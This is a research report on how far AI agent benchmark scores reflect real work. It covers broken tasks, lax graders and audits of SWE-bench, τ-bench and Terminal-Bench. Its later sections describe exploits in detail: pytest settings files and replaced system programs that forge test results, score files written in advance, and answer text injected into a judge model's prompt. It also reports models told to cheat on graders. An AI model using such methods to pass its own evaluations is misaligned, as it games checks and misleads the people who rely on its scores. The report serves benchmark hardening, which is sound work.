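# Do Benchmarks Measure What AI Agents Can Do in Real Work?

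## What an agent benchmark score is and two explanations for why it misleads

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for such agents, with a procedure for deciding whether the agent succeeded at each task. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks at which it succeeded. AI companies publish these scores when they release new models. OpenAI also uses them in decisions about safety and deployment, according to its July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

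Agents with high benchmark scores often do worse in real work than people would expect from the scores, and occasionally do better. According to the bug explanation, this gap comes from fixable faults in the benchmark, such as broken tasks, weak grading and leaked answers. According to the measurement explanation, a gap would remain even if every fault were fixed, because the score doesn't measure the ability people think it measures.

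### One task, from bug report to score

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, checks that new usernames contain only letters, digits and a few symbols. Someone reported that the check also accepted names ending in a line break. It used a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break. The developers fixed this by changing two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix.

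This episode is now a task in SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for programming agents. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. For each task, the agent gets the issue report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the fix or the tests.

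A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software around it that gives it prompts, tools and memory and carries out its commands. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a harness whose prompt contains the issue, the repository, the available tools, a budget for how much text the model may process, and an instruction not to modify the tests. The model then takes one action at a time in a simple loop. In a sensible run on the username bug, the model might search the code for the validator, write a short script that submits a name with a trailing line break, confirm that the validator accepts it, change the pattern, run the script again and stop.

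The agent produces a patch, a file listing the lines to change. A grader then turns the agent's product into a score, using tests, text matching, a check of the final state, or another model as judge. In SWE-bench, the grader applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For Django, such a test could submit a name with a final line break and check that it is rejected. Other tests passed before the fix and should still pass, so a patch that breaks something else earns no credit. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 of these tests per task. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit, and nobody reads the code. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

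### The chain from capability to claim

Anyone who reads a score of, say, 80% as news about real work is relying on a chain with four links:

capability → task success → grade → average score → claim about real work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names the conditions at the start of this chain. One of them, task validity, concerns the link between capability and task success. A task is valid when agents can solve it if and only if they have the capability it is meant to test. Some tasks can be passed without that capability. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that a trivial agent that returned empty replies and had no knowledge of ticketing rules passed 38% of the airline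 tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. A task can also be impossible for an agent that has the capability, for example when a website blocks the agent for sending too many requests.

Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. The tests for one SWE-bench task, which concerns the Python code checker pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. OpenAI points out that an agent can solve the problem without a function of that name, and its patch will then fail with an import error. Tests can also check too little and let a wrong patch pass.

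Because the score is an average of grades, 50% could come from an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks or from one that solves every task half the time, and the two would be very different to work with.

The last step, from the average score to a claim about work, is the largest inference, and neither of the conditions above covers it. Even if a benchmark had perfect task validity and outcome validity for the capability "fixing well-described bugs in popular Python libraries", a high score wouldn't show that an agent can do a software engineer's job. Psychologists call this issue construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended capability.

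Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, require that the capability being tested remain necessary for success along the whole path from task to score, given everything the agent can see, change and learn from feedback during the run. They add that a bad scoring path can produce a misleading score even when the agent does nothing strategic. The empty replies in τ-bench are an example.

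It can also be unclear whose capability a score measures, because an evaluation of "an agent" covers the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the OpenAI model fixed on a benchmark of command-line tasks but swapped the harness, and accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so they attribute it to time limits rather than a lack of ability. A company that uses a different harness from the one behind the published score is in effect using a different agent.

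### The main benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 original tasks and kept 500. The best model in the original 2023 paper resolved 1.96% of the full set. By February 2026, the top score on the Verified set was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, citing flawed tests and models having been trained on the solutions.

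SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, has 1,865 harder tasks from 41 code repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from startups' private code. OpenAI reports that top scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

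In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to help the customer while following the company's written policy. The grader compares the final database with the one correct final state and checks that the replies contain the required information. The benchmark also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task.

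*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Its 812 tasks range from looking up a past purchase to editing a project page. The grader matches the agent's answer against a reference, uses a language model to judge whether the two are equivalent, or inspects the state of the site.

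*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on the whole desktop rather than just the browser. It has 369 tasks in ordinary applications such as spreadsheets and email, each with its own checking script. Epoch AI notes that only the final state of the machine counts, so an agent that reaches the right result by an odd route still gets credit. A repaired version came out in July 2025, and a successor with longer tasks, OSWorld 2.0, came out in June 2026.

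Terminal-Bench tests work at the command line, from configuring networks to analyzing data. According to its launch page, each task has an isolated environment, a human-verified solution, and a set of tests. Its maintainers revise it more openly than most. Version 2.1, from May 2026, repaired 28 of 89 tasks, and version 4.0, from August, fixed another 19 and removed eight.

### What each explanation predicts

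The bug explanation is plausible because an agent benchmark is a large piece of software, with environments, dependencies, time limits and tests, and software of that size usually has bugs on release. In their notes to version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers describe benchmarks as "complex simulations that contain bugs". The bugs are in particular tasks, people can find them, and fixing them can change scores a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, before a researcher noticed, among other things, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score was 95% with the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness. Bugs are also getting easier to find, since agents can now do much of the auditing.

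On this view, once maintainers have fixed the faults, an agent's score should be close to the rate at which it completes comparable real tasks. Further fixes should shrink any remaining gap.

The measurement explanation is compatible with all of that. To enter a benchmark, a task has to fit into a prompt, and a program usually has to be able to check the result. Much of an engineer's work consists of getting a problem into that condition. To avoid faults like the pylint one, SWE-bench Pro's builders rewrote the problem statements, added lists of requirements, and named the functions and classes that the tests expect. These changes strengthen outcome validity, but they weaken the last link of the chain because they remove the work of figuring out what the person who filed the report wants. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their setting tests whether a model can implement a detailed request,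 not whether it can resolve ambiguity.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) similarly argues that the tasks in earlier terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so high scores may not reflect competence at routine work. It introduces a rival benchmark, so some self-promotion is to be expected. According to the abstract of *OSWorld2.0*, agents usually fail on its longer tasks because they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives midway, or guess when they should ask the user, and seldom because of basic clicking or coding. Short tasks with complete instructions give an agent few chances to fail in those ways, however well the grader works.

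If this explanation is right, the gap between benchmark scores and real work should remain even after the benchmarks' flaws are fixed. It should be small where real jobs resemble benchmark tasks, and large where requests are vague or a reviewer has standards that no test checks. Maintainers would still reject some patches that pass every test.

### Why both can be partly true

A little notation helps here. Let S be an agent's published score, S\* the score it would get on a fully repaired version of the benchmark, and R the share of comparable real tasks that it would complete acceptably. Then

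S − R = (S − S\*) + (S\* − R)

S − S\* is the effect of faults, and S\* − R is the gap that would remain without them. Under the bug explanation, S\* − R is close to zero, while under the measurement explanation it is large. Both terms could be substantial, and they could have opposite signs.

The sign of S − S\* matters because faults can lower scores as well as raise them. CORE-Bench is an extreme case. Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 also raised the scores of most of the agents its maintainers compared, by up to 12 points (Terminal-Bench, 2026), so S − S\* was negative for those agents. To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose an agent scores 60% before the repairs and 72% after them, and completes 50% of comparable real tasks. The repairs were correct, but they widened the gap between score and real performance from 10 points to 22. The bug explanation can account for scores that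 *overstate* real performance only if faults that inflate scores, such as thin tests, shortcuts or leaked answers, outweigh faults that penalise good work.

A benchmark may also misstate every agent's level and still rank the agents well. Buchanan and colleagues ranked 19 agents before and after the Terminal-Bench repairs, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The faults hardly mattered for choosing the better of two agents, but 12 points matter quite a lot when deciding how much work to hand over. The correlation also compares a faulty benchmark only with its repaired version, and neither with real work.

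Rankings can be less stable when the work itself changes. In the 2025 results of Deng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 resolved almost the same share of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, 42.7% and 41.8%, but only 9.1% and 15.7% of the tasks on startups' private code. Both explanations could account for this drop. The models may have seen some of the public code in training, which would be a fault in the benchmark, though its builders chose restrictively licensed projects to make that less likely. Or a startup's codebase may demand something that public projects don't. The private tasks may also simply be harder, and we can't tell from the scores alone what caused the drop.

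Nobody has a certified S\*. SWE-bench Verified was a repair of SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Pro was meant to avoid the problems of Verified. OpenAI recommended the move to Pro in February 2026, but in July it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A defender of the bug explanation can therefore attribute any remaining gap to faults that auditors haven't found yet, while a critic can attribute it to a failure of measurement. Telling the two explanations apart requires a criterion, which is an outcome outside the benchmark to check the scores against, such as a maintainer's decision to accept a code change.

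## Broken tasks and faulty graders

A benchmark can record the wrong result even when the agent makes an honest attempt, either because the task is impossible as written or because the grader misjudges the work. How strongly these faults support the bug explanation depends on how common they are and whether they raise scores more than they lower them.

### What goes wrong

The simplest fault is an impossible task. Some of OSWorld's checking scripts looked for particular elements on live websites. The websites changed, and Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points, which is about the largest drop possible, since 13 is 28% of 46.

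Other tasks omit a requirement that the grader checks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about listing the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the agent should use the name of the application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test requires "Sample" because the developers' code removes the ".app" ending, a step the instructions don't mention.

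Tests can also check for more than the task describes. The developers of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, fixed three problems with one function in a single pull request. The SWE-bench Verified task based on it describes only one of the problems, but the tests check all three. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the problem in the description and then failed the tests for the other two. Such mismatches are hard to avoid when tasks come from real projects, because developers discuss an issue at length with the person who reported it and write tests to check their own change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

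Some tests check too little, so an agent can pass them with a faulty patch. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The only relevant test removes values from the same rows of both inputs. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that passes this test but stops with an error when only x has missing values.

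Graders that compare text have similar problems. Some check only whether the right answer appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent that lists every possible answer passes. Language models used as judges can also accept wrong answers. In one WebArena task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but Zhu and colleagues report that the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53.

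### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned faults like these into a list of yes-or-no checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Some checks concern task validity, such as whether the environment is clean at the start of each task. Others concern outcome validity, such as whether the tests cover edge cases. The rest concern reporting, such as whether the builders publish the score of an agent that does nothing. The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. A benchmark is counted even if it has only one flaw, so the counts give little indication of how wrong the scores are. The team ran experiments on individual benchmarks to measure that.

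In one of these experiments, the do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, because the grader counts an unchanged database as success when the right response is to refuse a request. An agent that pasted the whole database into its reply passed slightly more, 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, because some tasks only require the reply to contain certain text. The do-nothing agent's airline score is still 38% under the stricter pass^k measure, whatever the value of k, because it passes the same tasks every time.

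In KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips. The grader runs the agent's kernel and a reference version on the same random numbers and compares the outputs. It varies the numbers but not the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory, so a kernel that fails on other shapes can pass. In some tasks, the numbers hardly affect the correct output. One such task is to compute the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns n numbers into n positive numbers adding up to 1. Their mean is always 1/n, so a kernel that returns 1/n without using its input could pass. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write harder test cases, checked them by hand, and ran them on a published collection of AI-written kernels. They found that the original grader overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. The faults they found in WebArena inflated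 scores by only 1.4 to 5.2 points.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one of the attacks, a time-based SQL injection, the attacker adds a command to a database query that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. The grader only searched the database's log for the word SLEEP, the command that causes the pause. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it, and this inflated success rates by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent had to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. The team became suspicious because agents kept succeeding, and found that the agents could reach the server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points. Overall, the repairs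 removed 33 points of overestimation.

### OpenAI's two audits

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, picking the ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI found flaws in 82, which is 59.4% of the problems it examined and 16.4% of the benchmark. In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required implementation details that the description doesn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked functionality that the description doesn't mention, and the remaining seven had other faults.

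These faults mostly make scores too low, partly because of how OpenAI chose its sample. It audited tasks that models failed, which picks up tests that are too strict but misses tests lax enough to let wrong solutions pass. The audit therefore gives a minimum for the share of flawed tasks and little evidence about undeserved passes.

The 82 flawed problems suggest a ceiling of 83.6%, the score an agent would get by solving all the others. The top score at the time was 80.9%. To score much higher, an agent would have to guess what the hidden tests required or remember the solution from its training data.

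OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a parallel review with five engineers per task, reviewers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

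The top model passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound. Even if the model passed every sound task, the remaining passes must come from broken ones:

80.3% − 70% = 10.3%

At least 10.3% of all tasks, about 75, were both broken and passed. That is a third of the broken tasks. The minimum is 7.7% using the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4% using the engineers' count.

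Lax tests can explain only some of the broken tasks that the model passed. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The model must also have passed tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. These make up at least 5% of all tasks on the engineers' figures and at least 3.6% on the agents'. The model may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the solution in training. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks broken. In any case, some tasks labeled broken can still be passed, so we can't simply subtract the broken tasks from the score.

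### How common the faults are

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) looked for faults on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, using Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major fault in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks, and 14.1% of coding tasks.

These percentages are rough. The team compared an earlier Claude model's findings on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the maintainers' repairs. The model had found two thirds of the problems that the maintainers fixed, but only 58% of its findings clearly matched one of those fixes, although some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. The team reports that average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after it dropped the flagged tasks. Part of that rise could be because hard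 tasks are more likely to be flagged, and dropping hard tasks raises the average.

Careful review before release doesn't prevent these faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted review and deliberate attempts to break it, and Buchanan and colleagues still found 28 of its 89 tasks in need of repair. In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 29%, the environment had problems such as too little memory. And in 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page, which no reviewer could have caught in advance. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

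Some faults also stay hidden until an agent is good enough to run into them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks? (2026)* gives the example of a grader whose overly strict tolerance became apparent only when it had to score a correct output in a different order. By studying the failed runs of strong agents, Dan and colleagues found 39 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro that an audit of the instructions and tests alone had missed. A benchmark may therefore seem to get worse as agents improve, even though its tasks haven't changed.

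### Passes that should have been failures

Estimates of how many passes are undeserved have grown as the methods for finding them have improved.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix on the new tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case by hand. They found that the existing tests were insufficient for 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified. They also found that the program that reads the test results often garbled the names of tests, for example when an entry in the log ran over two lines. Fixing both problems showed that 176 patches that had passed in Lite and 169 in Verified were wrong.

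These corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24.4%). Zhu and colleagues swap the original study's two percentages in an appendix. Many agents had nearly the same score, so even a small change in score could change an agent's rank. The top two agents on Verified fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a higher figure. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited as part of their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests on patches from three agents, 7.8% of the previously passing patches failed. They also generated new tests and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. Because a difference isn't necessarily an error, they examined 77 of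 these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them definitely incorrect. Altogether, they estimate that undeserved passes inflated the agents' scores by about six points.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most aggressive audit so far. For each passing patch, an AI agent lists what the instructions require, looks for requirements that the patch might violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the developers' own solution passes it, and a second AI agent throws out tests for anything the instructions don't ask for. Of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one valid test. On SWE-bench Verified, the tested model's score fell from 80.5% to 74.4%, close to the earlier estimate of six points. On SWE-bench Pro, it fell from 51.4% to 36.4%. DeepSWE's builders had written their own tests to avoid this problem, but the agents' combined score on that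 benchmark still fell from 45.7% to 25.8%.

These numbers call for caution because the audit examined only passing runs, so it could only lower scores, and because the results depend heavily on what AI agents decided the instructions implied. In a cheaper version of the method, the team reused each new test on every other patch for the same task. This rejected 64% of DeepSWE's passing runs instead of 43.5%, and the team attributes the disagreement mainly to ambiguous instructions. For example, a user who never thought about file names containing a colon may or may not consider a program defective for mishandling them. The number of wrong passes therefore depends partly on how much one expects an engineer to infer from a request, which debugging cannot settle.

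### Which way the errors push

Suppose an agent truly succeeds at a share p of the tasks. Let a be the share of its failures that the grader wrongly passes, and b the share of its successes that the grader wrongly rejects. Then

score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

and the error in the score is (1 − p)a − pb. The effect of a faulty grader therefore depends on how good the agent is. If a and b are both 10%, an agent that truly succeeds at 20% of tasks scores 26%, while one that succeeds at 90% scores 82%. Weak agents have many failures that a lax test might pass, and strong agents have many successes that a strict test might reject.

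The Terminal-Bench repairs fit this pattern. Most of the 19 agents scored higher after the repairs, but the two weakest, which had both scored below 40%, scored slightly lower. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks even when the grading is fair. Much of the change came from five tasks, on which at most 15% of attempts had passed before the maintainers corrected the grading and over half passed afterward.

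In the largest repair to date, Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and removed 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When one rewrote an instruction, a second who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The table sorts the faults by their usual effect.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect on scores |
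|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Lowers |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers |
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | Lowers |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Raises |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Raises |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by 403 to 56. The third row exaggerates the imbalance, since many of its repairs were small changes to grading files, such as no longer running unrelated tests, and some may never have affected a result. Without that row, the ratio is still 156 to 56. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). It had some advantage, because the auditors used its own failed runs, among others, to find faults.

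The 99.4% score comes from a benchmark that still has faults. Dan and colleagues found tests that check too little in 34 tasks, less than 5% of the original 731. On the same 731 tasks, Yao and colleagues used TestJack to reject 29.2% of the passing runs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts tasks and the second counts patches that violate some requirement. But the engineers on the repair project added almost no new tests. If they noticed that a task's tests were too thin, they usually dropped the task, and otherwise they left the tests unchanged. The repair dealt thoroughly with faults that make agents look worse than they are, but much less thoroughly with the undeserved passes that could explain why agents look better on benchmarks than in real work.

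## How an agent can score without doing the task, and whether patching stops it

The wrong passes described so far came from agents that attempted the task and made mistakes. An agent can also pass without attempting the task by taking advantage of a flaw in the benchmark's software. Security researchers call this an exploit. The hack rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks on which an exploit earns credit.

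In April 2026, a team at UC Berkeley published exploits for eight well-known agent benchmarks. The exploits solved no tasks, yet they scored 100% or very close to it on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general-purpose assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, 2026).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) published a fuller study in May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They introduced BenchJack, a program that searches benchmarks for exploits, and ran it on ten benchmarks. They then had an AI agent repair the holes and searched again. This tests the bug explanation directly, because repairs should close the holes if they are ordinary bugs.

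### What the SWE-bench grader trusted

SWE-bench's grader applies the agent's patch inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs, and runs the developers' tests there. It first restores the test files to their original state, so an agent can't pass by editing the tests. But it leaves in place any files the patch adds. Pytest, which runs the tests in many Python projects, automatically loads a settings file with a particular name, and that file can change how pytest reports results. A patch that adds such a file can make every test appear to have passed, whatever the code does. Using a nine-line file of this kind, BenchJack passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

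The grading was flawed because it relied on the test report as independent evidence. The process that produces the report also runs the agent's code, so the agent can write the report itself.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier incidents of this kind and sorted the causes into eight classes. The examples in the table come from their audit of ten benchmarks. Five of these have already appeared in this report: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. The others are FrontierSWE (very long programming tasks), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), SkillsBench (coding skills), NetArena (computer networks) and AgentBench (a mixture).

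| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | In SkillsBench, the agent has administrator rights in the container where the tests later run |
| The answers come with the test | NetArena's public code repository contains the answers to 5,000 of its questions |
| The grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench's grader executed any database answer that was formatted as a list |
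| The agent can address the judge | WebArena pasted the agent's answer into the judge model's instructions with nothing to mark it off |
| Text matching is too loose | In WebArena, one answer listing every number from 0 to 999 passes many counting tasks |
| The scoring logic has gaps | In Terminal-Bench, a run that produced no test results counted as a pass |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can forge | FrontierSWE read the score from a file that the agent could write in advance |
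| The agent has more permissions than it needs | MLE-bench gives agents internet access, and the data behind its hidden answers is online |

The classes overlap. In different parts of the paper, the team classifies the SWE-bench flaw as a shared environment, as forged output and as a gap in scoring logic. Flaws can also combine. For example, internet access doesn't raise an agent's score unless there is something useful to download.

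The team turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks. The questions include whether the grader runs outside the agent's container, whether the agent can reach the reference answers, and whether an agent that does nothing scores zero.

### How BenchJack works

BenchJack directs a coding agent, in this study Claude Code, through three stages. First, the agent reads the benchmark's source code, finds the scripts that run and score the tasks, and maps every point where something the tested model controls reaches the grader. Second, it checks for each of the eight classes of flaw in turn, recording where each flaw is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects. Third, it writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it until it passes as many tasks as possible.

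An exploit counts only if it would work in an official run. The run must start in the documented way, with a normal harness and unmodified benchmark files, and the exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model during the run. Without this rule, finding exploits would be pointless, because anyone who controls the grader can award any score.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the hack rate ranged from 90% on SkillsBench to 100% on six others. On AgentBench it was 33%, where the exploit worked only on the database tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task produced the high hack rates.

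Some of the exploits only loosely follow the rule. In the WebArena audit, the program that stood in for the tested model also received the calls meant for the judge, and it approved its own answers. For tasks graded on the content of a web page, a stand-in website supplied the required content. A model in an official run controls neither the judge nor the website, so the 100% hack rate overstates what a model could have done. It could still have opened the file that contains WebArena's answers, because the browser allowed it. The MLE-bench exploit downloads the original competition data, although the auditing agent's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat.

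### What happened after the repairs

Wang and colleagues gave each exploit and the list of flaws to a second coding agent, which repaired the benchmark. Almost none of the original exploits worked afterward, but BenchJack then searched the repaired benchmarks and found a new exploit for every one. Only four of the repairs cut the hack rate by more than half.

| Benchmark | Hack rate before repair | Hack rate after repair and new search | What the new exploit used |
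|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | A score file written in advance |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Answers recovered from public competition data |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | A replaced system program that fakes test results |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Replaced testing programs |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Submitted code that forges test results |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Submitted code that alters a library the grader uses |
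| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Forged test results, in Python projects only |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Checks that still ran in the agent's environment |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Declaring the task impossible |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | One answer that lists many possible answers |

The repair for SWE-bench Verified rejected any patch containing a file that pytest loads automatically. The new exploit put its code in an ordinary project file and had the project load it. A list of forbidden file names can't solve the problem, because the tests have to load the project they test.

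Terminal-Bench tried a cleverer repair, in which the grader accepted only test results printed between two secret markers that the agent could not guess. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the system program that runs the test script. The replacement printed fake results, which appeared between the markers just as genuine ones would.

Leaked solutions cause a similar problem. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found that a patch could block a recorded exploit but leave the protected information available by another route. They therefore replay the old exploit, run new agents on the repaired task, and examine every new pass. In their three case studies, no agent reached the protected information after the final patch, and they judged all the new passes legitimate. Careful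 repair can therefore work, but three cases are too few to tell how often it does.

Wang and colleagues also repeatedly patched the four benchmarks where the first patches had worked best. The hack rate fell with each round. After three rounds, it was under 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

### Bugs and design choices

According to Wang and colleagues, the flaws that survived patching are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". A bug is a local mistake that a repair can block, such as letting WebArena's browser open the file with the answers. Running the agent and the grader in the same container with the same rights is a design choice. Adding checks to the grader doesn't solve this problem, because each check is a file or program that the agent can also alter. The remedy is to grade the work somewhere the agent has never had access to.

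The team found that the best predictor of whether patches held was whether the grader's input came from a separate user account, process or container. In SWE-bench Pro, the patches moved the reading of test logs outside the container, made the working files read-only, and cut off the network. The new exploit then failed on all 465 tasks from non-Python projects. It still passed 171 of the 266 tasks from Python projects (64%), because code in a Python project can interfere with pytest from inside.

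The team picked the four benchmarks for repeated repair because the first patches had worked on them, so this argument is partly circular. Some benchmarks also don't fit the paper's sorting. OSWorld appears both as an example of good separation and on a list of benchmarks that code changes can't defend. MLE-bench's repair moved the hidden answers out of the agent's container, but the hack rate stayed at 99% because agents could still work out the answers from public data.

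*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it tests separation and patching independently, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Separation means running the grader in a fresh container that receives only the agent's expected output files. In patching, one AI agent looks for exploits and another fixes them, for up to 15 rounds. The team then told Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the fixes, to cheat. The table shows the share of tasks on which it cheated successfully at least once in three attempts.

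| Version of the benchmark | No help | Given known exploits | Able to read the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Patching only | 54% | 94% | 97% |
| Separation only | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| Separation and patching | 18% | 7% | 72% |

Without separation, nearly every task was still open to already public exploits after 15 rounds of patching, which supports Wang and colleagues' main claim. But separation alone isn't sufficient, because Opus 5 could still exploit almost half the tasks with it in place.

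One reason is that the grader has to receive the agent's work, which can contain the exploit. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench 3 in which the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A separate grader rebuilt the whole project from scratch, but the agent's submission contained a setting that switched off Lean's central check, so the grader accepted a false proof. The study also compared six standard isolation measures and found that none of them helped when errors counted as passes or when the success criterion was inadequate. Hao Wang and Dawn Song worked on both this study and BenchJack.

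These structural flaws can still be repaired, although moving a grader to another container takes more work than changing a line of code. Any points that agents gain through them therefore belong to S − S\*, the part of the gap that comes from faults, and aren't evidence for the measurement explanation.

### What a hack rate of zero means

A BenchJack result of zero means that the auditor found no further exploit with the information and time it had. Its instructions were also to keep things simple and not to look for several ways of cheating. If it finds one exploit that works everywhere, it may therefore miss others until somebody patches the first.

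In the first audit of AgentBench, for example, the exploit passed 300 database tasks and none of the others. After the repair, BenchJack passed 135 tasks that involve operating a computer, all of which had looked safe in the first audit. The hack rate fell from 33% to 15%, but the flaws BenchJack exploited after the repair had probably been there from the start.

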